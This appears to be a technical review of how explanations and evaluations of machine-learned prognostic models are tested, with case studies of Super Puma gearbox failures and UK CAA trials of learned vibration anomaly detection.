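An attribution map can look convincing even if it hardly depends on the model. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random ones and found that some saliency methods still produced much the same picture. Such methods may outline patterns in the input rather than explain what the network learned. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), which includes a reporting checklist, asks researchers to publish such a randomisation check, along with at least one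 measure of faithfulness and one of stability.

A common test of faithfulness, called deletion, is to remove the inputs that the method ranks highest and measure how far the prediction moves. In *Do RUL explanations hold up?*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) did this for 40 engines from the C-MAPSS set FD001. They also did the reverse, restoring only the highest-ranked readings to a blank input. To test stability, they added noise equal to 5% of each sensor's normal variation and, separately, trained a second network from a different random starting point.

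| Method | Change in prediction after removing the top 20% | Remaining difference after restoring only the top 20% | Rank correlation after adding noise | Rank correlation between two trained networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 35.8 cycles | 11.7 cycles | 0.98 | 0.63 |
| Occlusion | 35.3 cycles | 10.7 cycles | 0.98 | 0.56 |
| Attention | 12.6 cycles | 39.1 cycles | 0.98 | Not tested |

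Attention did much worse on both tests of faithfulness but was just as stable under noise. Stability alone is therefore poor evidence that an explanation is right. The attention map gave every sensor the same weight at each time step, so it could not single out any sensor.

The table does not compare the three methods on equal terms. Nguyen and colleagues tested attention on a transformer and the other two methods on an LSTM, so the difference may partly reflect the networks. They do not report how far predictions moved when they removed a random 20% of readings, which would show how much of the 35 cycles came from choosing the right ones. The deletion test also favours occlusion, because occlusion ranks readings using a smaller version of the same test. On FD002 and FD004, which have six flight conditions, deletion moved predictions by 61 and 52 cycles for occlusion and by 42 and 35 for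 integrated gradients.

More generally, deletion can produce combinations of readings that no real engine would. Nguyen and colleagues replaced readings with the sensor's average, which can pair a failing compressor's temperature with a healthy compressor's pressure. The network's response to such a combination may be weak evidence of how it treats real engines. A stricter test is to retrain the network without the deleted readings, but this takes much more computation.

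The low agreement between the two LSTMs' explanations matters most for an assurance case. Both networks were trained on data from the same engines, yet their explanations ranked the readings quite differently. Part of the reason is probably that some sensors carry the same information. If two temperatures rise together as a compressor wears, one network may rely on the first and another on the second, and their accuracy will differ little. An attribution can then be faithful to its network and still be unreliable as a diagnosis of the engine. A developer who retrains a model after approval would need to check its explanations again.

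### The same input with different explanations

An earlier evaluation, *On the Soundness of XAI in Prognostics and Health Management (PHM)* (Solís-Martín, Galán-Páez and Borrego-Díaz, 2023), found an even more basic problem. It compared five explanation methods on a convolutional network trained on N-CMAPSS, using 256 samples, each with 20 series of 160 readings. It scored the explanations on eight properties, including whether identical inputs received identical explanations.

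SHAP scored zero for repeatability when it replaced parts of the input with random noise or local averages, so the same engine data got a different explanation each time. LIME scored at most 0.012 with the same replacements. Both methods scored a perfect 1 with a constant replacement value. An engineer who reads only that a developer "used SHAP" therefore doesn't know whether the explanation is repeatable.

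Solís-Martín and colleagues concluded that the best method was Grad-CAM, which highlights regions of the input using gradients from one of the network's layers. It had the highest score on five of the eight properties. But two of these were ties at 1, and two were measures on which a higher score appears to be worse by the paper's own definitions. One of the two is the change in prediction error after the supposedly unimportant readings are removed, which should be small if they are unimportant. Grad-CAM's clear win was on stability, where it scored 0.65, compared with 0.55 and 0.23 for the best versions of LIME and SHAP. The researchers had also tried many more settings for Grad-CAM than for the other methods.

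Neither of these evaluations randomised the network's weights. They give good reasons to distrust raw attention weights and unrepeatable versions of SHAP and LIME, but they do not establish which method engineers should trust.

### Catching a model that counts flights

Attribution is more useful for finding a shortcut, a pattern that predicts failure in the training data without measuring damage. In *Explainable, Interpretable & Trustworthy AI for Intelligent Digital Twin* (2023), SHAP values for one prediction of remaining useful life (RUL) suggested that the "cycle" input had a large effect. This is a good reason to investigate, though not necessarily a fault, because age is real evidence about wear.

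Suppose a fleet's engines usually last about 200 flights. A model could predict RUL fairly well by subtracting the number of flights flown from 200. If a fast-growing fault destroyed an engine at flight 130, the model would still predict 70 flights remaining.

If an attribution gives the flight count a large share, developers can check whether the prediction depends mostly on the count by changing it while keeping the sensor readings the same. If the prediction falls by about one flight for every flight added, whatever the sensor readings are, it comes mostly from the count. Developers can also give the model readings from a badly worn young engine, or retrain it without the count and see how much accuracy it loses.

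This use of attribution doesn't require a perfect explanation, because the follow-up tests provide the evidence. A reassuring attribution map is less useful, because a model without a flight count may still infer age from a sensor that drifts steadily, and the map would highlight that sensor as if it measured wear. Nguyen and colleagues found that for the three FD001 engines closest to failure, integrated gradients highlighted pressures and temperatures related to the compressor, the part that wears in that dataset. They rightly present this as an illustration, not as evidence.

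### Do explanations improve maintenance decisions?

Few trials seem to have measured whether explanations help maintenance engineers make better decisions. Nguyen and colleagues recommend occlusion or integrated gradients for reports that engineers will read, but neither they nor Solís-Martín and colleagues tested the explanations on engineers. *Explainable Predictive Maintenance* (2024), a survey, found that many explanations were intended only for the model's designer. It suggests that developers, managers and mechanics may need different kinds of explanation.

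An earlier paper with the same main title, *Explainable Predictive Maintenance* (2023), argues that results depend much less on the accuracy of alarms than on what operators do about them. This may understate the importance of accuracy, since operators can't respond to an alarm that is never raised, but it is a good reason to measure decisions as well as predictions.

A useful trial would show some engineers only the prediction and others the prediction with an explanation. It would need to include wrong predictions, because an explanation can make those more persuasive too. Suppose engineers review 100 predictions, of which 90 are right and 10 dangerously overestimate RUL.

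| | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right predictions accepted | 81 of 90 | 87 of 90 |
| Dangerous predictions rejected | 4 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Correct decisions in total | 85 | 89 |
| Failing parts left in service | 6 | 8 |

In this invented example, the explanation improves the total score and would probably raise the engineers' trust in the model, but more failing parts stay in service. A questionnaire about trust would not reveal this, so a trial should report how often engineers accept dangerous predictions separately from how often they reject good ones.

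### The case for simpler models

One response to these problems is to use a model that people can understand without a separate explanation. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued for such models in general in 2019, because an explanation of a black box must, she said, sometimes misrepresent it. If the explanation always matched the model, people could use the explanation instead.

Salinas-Camus and colleagues consider two kinds of prognostic model more interpretable by design. A hidden Markov model divides wear into stages, so an engineer can read off the current stage and the average time spent in each. A particle filter lets an engineer see which of the possible wear curves the new readings support. These models are not necessarily less accurate, since both had lower errors than a recurrent network in the FD001 test described earlier.

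Even a readable model can be misread. Salinas-Camus and colleagues describe a model for composite materials whose four stages were meant to represent matrix cracking, separation of the layers, fibre breakage and failure. Its developers had not strictly established that the stages matched these kinds of damage. Paris' law is simpler, but its constant can hide a faulty strain gauge. Simple models also work poorly on raw vibration data, and a learned model may be needed to extract any useful signal.

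A reasonable compromise is to let a learned model estimate something an engineer can inspect, and leave the forecast to an equation. For example, the gearbox model by Kundu and colleagues estimates the pitted area of the gear teeth before calculating the remaining cycles. A mechanic who opens the gearbox can compare the estimated area with the real one long before the gear fails. This tests the learned model, but not the equation for how the pitted area will grow.

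### What regulators ask of explanations

Salinas-Camus and colleagues cite the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) as a legal reason for interpretable prognostics, because the failure of a critical part can endanger people. This is a weak basis, since the GDPR's rules on automated decisions cover decisions about individuals that use their personal data, and vibration data from a gearbox is not personal data.

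EASA's guidance on machine learning is more relevant, although it isn't binding. It separates explanations by who needs them. Developers, certification staff and accident investigators need to understand how the system behaves and reconstruct what it did, so the system has to record the data this requires. People who use the output need clear and relevant information at the right time and in the right detail, including an indication of how reliable the output is.

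For the engine bearing monitor, an assessor might therefore want the results of deletion, randomisation and retraining tests, and a record of the readings behind each prediction. A mechanic would find it more useful to have the predicted life and its lower limit, the debris and vibration readings that had changed, and an instruction to inspect the chip detector. A heat map of 3,200 readings, like those in the N-CMAPSS evaluation, would do little to help decide whether the aircraft can fly.

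## What has happened where monitoring was relied on in service?

Helicopter gearboxes have one of the longest records of regulated monitoring, and that record includes two fatal accidents in which a gear broke with almost no usable warning. Both faults grew in a way the designers had not expected and the sensors were poorly placed to detect. In trials, learned anomaly detection found some faults that the existing software missed, but operators rarely found out what was wrong with the parts they removed, so the trials could not establish a miss rate.

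Since June 1999, the UK has required vibration monitoring on passenger helicopters with more than nine seats. The helicopters in these accidents had software that reduced each vibration recording to numbers called condition indicators and compared some of them with alarm thresholds. Because the software used signal processing rather than machine learning, the accidents provide evidence about sensors and assumptions but do not test learned models.

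### G-REDL and the single particle

On 1 April 2009, the Super Puma helicopter G-REDL was flying from a North Sea oil platform to Aberdeen when its main gearbox broke apart and the rotor came off. All 16 people aboard died. *Report on the accident to Aerospatiale (Eurocopter) AS332 L2 Super Puma* (Jarvis and Sleight, 2011) traced the failure to a fatigue crack in one of eight second-stage planet gears. These gears circle a central gear, and each turns on its own bearing. The gear's inner surface is also the bearing's outer race, so a crack that starts in the race can split the gear.

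The helicopter had 18 accelerometers, but only one covered both stages of planet gears. A planet bearing's faint, high-frequency vibration had to travel through moving parts to reach it. The software calculated 98 indicators for this part of the gearbox, of which 18, all for gears, had alarm thresholds. The bearing indicators had no thresholds, and some were invalid because the software used the wrong gear ratios. The manufacturer reviewed the vibration data for known cases of spalling in these planet bearings and found no change in any case.

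The main protection was therefore a magnetic chip detector. On 25 March, 36 flight hours before the accident, engineers found one particle on it. The particle had come from the race of the gear that later failed, but the engineers took it for silver or cadmium plating, which the manual classed as unimportant. The manual also required them to open that part of the gearbox if they found a particle there, but they did not open it after a confused exchange with the manufacturer, whose staff thought the particles had come from a different detector. Engineers kept checking the detector over the next 31 flight hours and found no more particles.

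The monitoring system recorded 667 chip warnings on 24 March, but the ground computer's summary showed none because the data card had not closed properly. The investigators could not explain why there were so many warnings, but a recording fault may have caused them.

The designers had assumed that planet gears would fail by spalling, which normally releases many particles. Jarvis and Sleight could not establish how this crack began, but they recovered about three-quarters of the race and found that part undamaged. A crack that starts below the surface may release no metal until it is deep. After the accident, the manufacturer told operators that fatigue cracks grow faster than surface damage and produce fewer particles.

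The same assumption made another design choice look safe. A ring of magnets stopped debris from the planet gears contaminating the rest of the gearbox, but it also kept that debris from reaching a second chip detector. This would have mattered less if the gears had shed plenty of debris.

In the oil-debris example earlier, metal became detectable 300 flight hours before failure. If it became detectable only 36 hours before failure, a check every 100 hours would have a 36% chance of falling within that period, and a check every 500 hours a 7% chance. G-REDL's operator checked every 25 hours and found the particle, so the immediate problem was recognising what the particle meant.

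Maintenance staff can respond wrongly even when a gearbox sheds plenty of debris. In 1980, a related Puma crashed in Brunei, killing all 12 people aboard, probably after a second-stage planet gear failed. Its gearbox had been shedding large amounts of metal for six weeks, but maintenance staff misread the permitted amount because they did not recognise a metric unit.

### A quiet period, and a second accident

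A period without new particles can be misleading, as it was on another Super Puma, G-REDN. In March 2011, engineers found several small particles and monitored the gearbox closely for 25 flight hours. They found no more, so they returned to normal checks. A routine inspection 87 flight hours after the first discovery found three more particles, and the workshop then found five spalled areas on a planet gear. The chip detector had given no electrical warning. It needed a particle about 2.3 mm long to complete its circuit, and the one engineers measured was about 2 mm.

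After G-REDL, regulators required operators to remove the magnets and check the chip detector more often. These changes did not prevent a similar accident on 29 April 2016, when LN-OJF, an EC225 (a type later renamed the H225), lost its main rotor near Bergen, Norway. The FAA's *Airbus Helicopters EC 225 LP Super Puma* attributes the accident to the failure of one of the eight second-stage planet gears and reports 13 deaths.

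The Norwegian investigators concluded in 2018 that the crack began at a microscopic pit in the bearing race. It spread beneath the surface, released only a few particles, then turned towards the gear teeth and broke the gear before anyone detected it. The designers had not anticipated this kind of failure. A physics-informed model that equated planet-gear damage with spalling would have contained the same mistake, and more data from spalled gears would not have corrected it.

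### Trials of learned anomaly detection

The UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) was already looking for better ways to analyse vibration. In 2002, engineers had found a large crack in a Super Puma's bevel pinion, a gear in the main gearbox, only because a secondary crack happened to release a fragment of metal. Several vibration indicators had been changing, but none had triggered an alarm. The CAA's *Intelligent Management of Helicopter Vibration Health Monitoring Data* (2012) describes a machine-learned system that GE Aviation developed and tested with Bristow Helicopters.

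There were too few recorded faults to train a fault classifier, so GE modelled normal behaviour instead. For a set of indicators x, its model estimates how common such a combination is in the fleet:

p(x) = Σ w_k N(x; μ_k, S_k).

Each term represents a bell-shaped cluster of readings with its own weight w_k, centre μ_k and spread S_k. The system raises an alert when the score is too low in at least three of the last four recordings. It uses separate models to detect unusual values and unusual trends.

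As with the out-of-domain detectors described earlier, the combination of readings matters. Suppose two indicators usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. If one is 1.5 standard deviations above its average and the other 1.5 below, neither would trigger an ordinary alarm. The squared distance of the pair from normal is

(1.5² + 2 × 0.9 × 1.5 × 1.5 + 1.5²)/(1 − 0.9²) = 45,

which is equivalent to a single reading 6.7 standard deviations from its average.

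Old fleet data also contain faults that nobody noticed. GE assumed that 8% of the data were bad, mainly because of sensor problems, and removed the clusters that seemed least typical of gearboxes in general. This method cannot remove a fault so common that it looks normal.

When GE ran the finished system on the 2002 records, it flagged the cracked pinion about 40 flight hours before the gearbox was removed. That was encouraging, but the developers already knew about this crack and had built the system partly to find it.

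Bristow then used the system on its Super Pumas for six months in 2006 and for most of 2008. GE described 15 example cases from the first trial and 15 more from 2007 and 2008. One case in each group appears in two rows of the table.

| Outcome | 2006 | 2007–08 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the learned system flagged the fault | 6 | 1 |
| Both systems flagged the fault | 4 | 9 |
| Only the existing system flagged the fault | 1 | 0 |
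| Existing system gave a false or early alert | 1 | 1 |
| Learned system gave a false or early alert | 2 | 1 |
| Learned system's alert remained unexplained | 2 | 4 |

Five of the six extra faults in 2006 were in the monitoring equipment. Finding them is useful, because a broken sensor cannot detect a failing gear, but it is not evidence that the system finds more failing gears. The sixth was a possible gearbox fault. Bristow removed that gearbox because of metal in its oil, and nobody established where the metal came from.

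The missed fault was damage to tail rotor bearings. GE suspected that similar problems in the training data had made the readings look normal, or that a model with eight indicators was not sensitive enough to a change in one of them. It added models that used only shaft vibration, and these flagged the missed fault when GE reran the data. They also flagged two other tail rotors for which the existing system had raised alerts, which is better evidence because GE had not designed the models around those cases.

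One false alert came from an unusual combination of readings like the one calculated above. Each indicator was within the fleet's normal range, but the relationship between two of them was abnormal. GE could not explain the abnormality and decided no action was necessary.

False alarms are hard to count because one persistent fault can trigger many alerts. In the first trial, the learned system produced 14.9 alerts per 100 flight hours, compared with 13.9 for the existing system. In the second, the learned system produced 13.6 and the existing system 15.8, although a new filter may have hidden some of the existing system's alerts from operators. A stricter threshold would have cut the learned system's rate to 5.3 and still flagged 14 of the 15 later examples. But GE had chosen those examples from cases that had already attracted attention, so they do not show how many other faults the threshold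 would miss.

The greatest weakness in the results is the definition of a correct alert. GE counted an alert as correct if Bristow decided that maintenance was needed, or if the readings returned to normal afterwards. Replacing a healthy gearbox can also bring unusual readings back to normal, because every gearbox vibrates slightly differently. Bristow asked for workshop reports on several of the parts it removed but received none during either trial.

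### From the trials to wider use

The CAA concluded that the system was effective and practical, and expected it or an equivalent to raise gearbox monitoring to a satisfactory standard. GE also tried the system for three months on the UK's military Chinooks. By the end of 2011, AgustaWestland had licensed it for the AW139, and Eurocopter was developing its own version for the EC225 and EC175. *The Application of Advanced Anomaly Detection to Tail Rotor HUMS Data* (CAA, 2012) extended the method to tail rotors, using records from three earlier accidents and incidents.

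After the G-REDL accident, investigators asked GE to run the learned system on the helicopter's vibration data. It found nothing related to the failing planet gear, and the readings were well within the normal range for the fleet. This shows that a better learning method could not recover the warning from the indicators the helicopter had recorded. Some of the bearing indicators were invalid, however, so the result does not rule out that another vibration method could have found the crack.

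Monitoring is easier to approve when engineers know where a crack will start and can put a sensor over that spot. Delta Air Lines has used such sensors on wing fittings of Boeing 737s, and Boeing has accepted them as an alternative to a visual inspection. Each sensor is a thin patch with fine channels, some of which hold a vacuum. If a crack opens beneath the patch, air leaks in and the vacuum fails.

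Developers can test these sensors on many cracks grown in laboratory samples, which is much cheaper than waiting for gearboxes to fail. The sensors detect cracks without a learned model, do not predict remaining life, and cannot detect a crack that starts outside the patch. Their approval is therefore poor evidence for a model that has to recognise many kinds of damage from a distance.

### Why a removed part leaves the question open

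When an operator removes a part because of a warning, nobody finds out whether it would have failed. A fleet with no failures could therefore have an excellent monitor, one that gives too many warnings, or parts that were unlikely to fail anyway. The CAA believes that vibration monitoring contributed significantly to the fall in helicopter accidents after the early 1990s, but the accident rate alone cannot separate its effect from that of other improvements.

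Workshop findings can answer part of the question, but only if they also cover parts that raised no alert. Suppose an operator removes 30 gearboxes after alerts, and the workshop finds damage in 12. Another 200 reach their scheduled overhaul without an alert, and 8 of those are damaged. The alerts were right 40% of the time, and the monitor caught 12 of the 20 damaged gearboxes, or 60%. If the workshop examined only the 30 with alerts, the operator would know about only 12 damaged gearboxes and could easily believe the monitor had caught them all.

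Even the 60% refers to damage rather than failure. Perhaps only two of the 20 damaged gearboxes would have failed before their next inspection, and the monitor might have caught both, one or neither.

### Scoring forecasts before anything fails

*Evaluation of Remaining Useful Life Prediction Algorithms* (Roychoudhury, Sheth and Wassar, 2026) proposes a way to check forecasts on equipment that never runs to failure. The method treats the current sensor reading as the failure threshold and measures how well earlier forecasts predicted when the equipment would reach that reading.

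Suppose the pressure drop across a filter reaches 2 psi on day 200. On day 100, the model had predicted that this would take another 160 days, but it took only 100. In general, if the model made a forecast at time t′ and the present time is t, the forecast passes when

(1 − α)(t − t′) ≤ predicted time ≤ (1 + α)(t − t′).

With a tolerance α of 40%, the prediction had to be between 60 and 140 days, so it failed. The software scores many past forecasts this way, usually giving more weight to recent ones, and rates the model "good" if the weighted share that passes is at least half. A second test checks only whether earlier forecasts of today's sensor reading were close to the actual value.

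Roychoudhury and colleagues tried both tests on four industrial systems. The table shows the weighted share of forecasts that passed at one example date for each.

| Equipment | Sensor reading within 20% | Time to reach it within 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Gas filter | 62% | 14% |
| Electrical bushing | 100% | 14% |
| Oil heater | 36% | 0% |
| Gas separation membrane | 100% | 40% |

All four timing results count as "bad", although two of the models had predicted the sensor reading within tolerance every time. This can happen when equipment changes slowly. If a reading has risen by 10% in a year, a forecast of no change made at the start of that year is still within 20% of the right value, but it never reaches today's reading. For the filter and the heater, the failed timing forecasts tended to overestimate the time dangerously.

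The choice of test therefore matters when a supplier reports a single score. The paper's summary score for the bushing was a perfect 1.00 over the last 30% of the record, but this score was based on the sensor test. An operator who relied on it could miss the poor timing forecasts.

The method assumes that wear moves steadily in one direction, that its mechanism stays the same, and that the sensor is accurate. Maintenance or a change in operating conditions can invalidate the comparison. Roychoudhury and colleagues call good performance on their test necessary but not sufficient for reliable prognosis, because a model can predict gradual wear well and still fail when damage accelerates near the end of a component's life. "Necessary" may be too strong for safety, since the test allows the same error in either direction, so a cautious model that always predicted failure too early could fail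 it.

G-REDL's planet-gear readings stayed normal up to the last recordings before the gearbox broke apart. A model that predicted continued normal readings would therefore have passed the sensor test even though a crack was growing.

### Opening the parts

Rajamani describes teardown data, meaning what the workshop finds when it disassembles a part, as the most direct way to check a monitoring system. For a fair test, the developer should record the predicted type and extent of damage before the workshop opens the part. The sample should include parts that reached overhaul without a warning, and the workshop should report healthy parts as well as damaged ones.

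Teardowns can also test the assumed failure process, if the workshop looks for more than the expected damage. Before the G-REDL accident, the manufacturer believed that damage to a planet gear's race did not threaten the helicopter, so it did not routinely send spalled gears to its laboratory. The laboratory examined one gear removed in 2005 but did not identify a crack that had spread from the spalling into the body of the gear. Jarvis and Sleight thought finding this crack might have led to precautions before the accident.

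The manufacturer's records listed nine cases of planet-gear spalling between 2001 and 2009, but the list was incomplete. Investigators heard that workshops had thrown away rejected gears without sending them for examination. Jarvis and Sleight recommended that the manufacturer fully examine rejected parts critical to the gearbox, and that the CAA's guidance provide for operators to receive detailed workshop reports.

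A teardown cannot show how much longer a part would have lasted. To find out, engineers could run some removed parts to failure on a test rig under loads like those in service. This would be expensive, but even a few tests could show whether the model overestimated remaining life and whether the parts failed in the way its developers had assumed.
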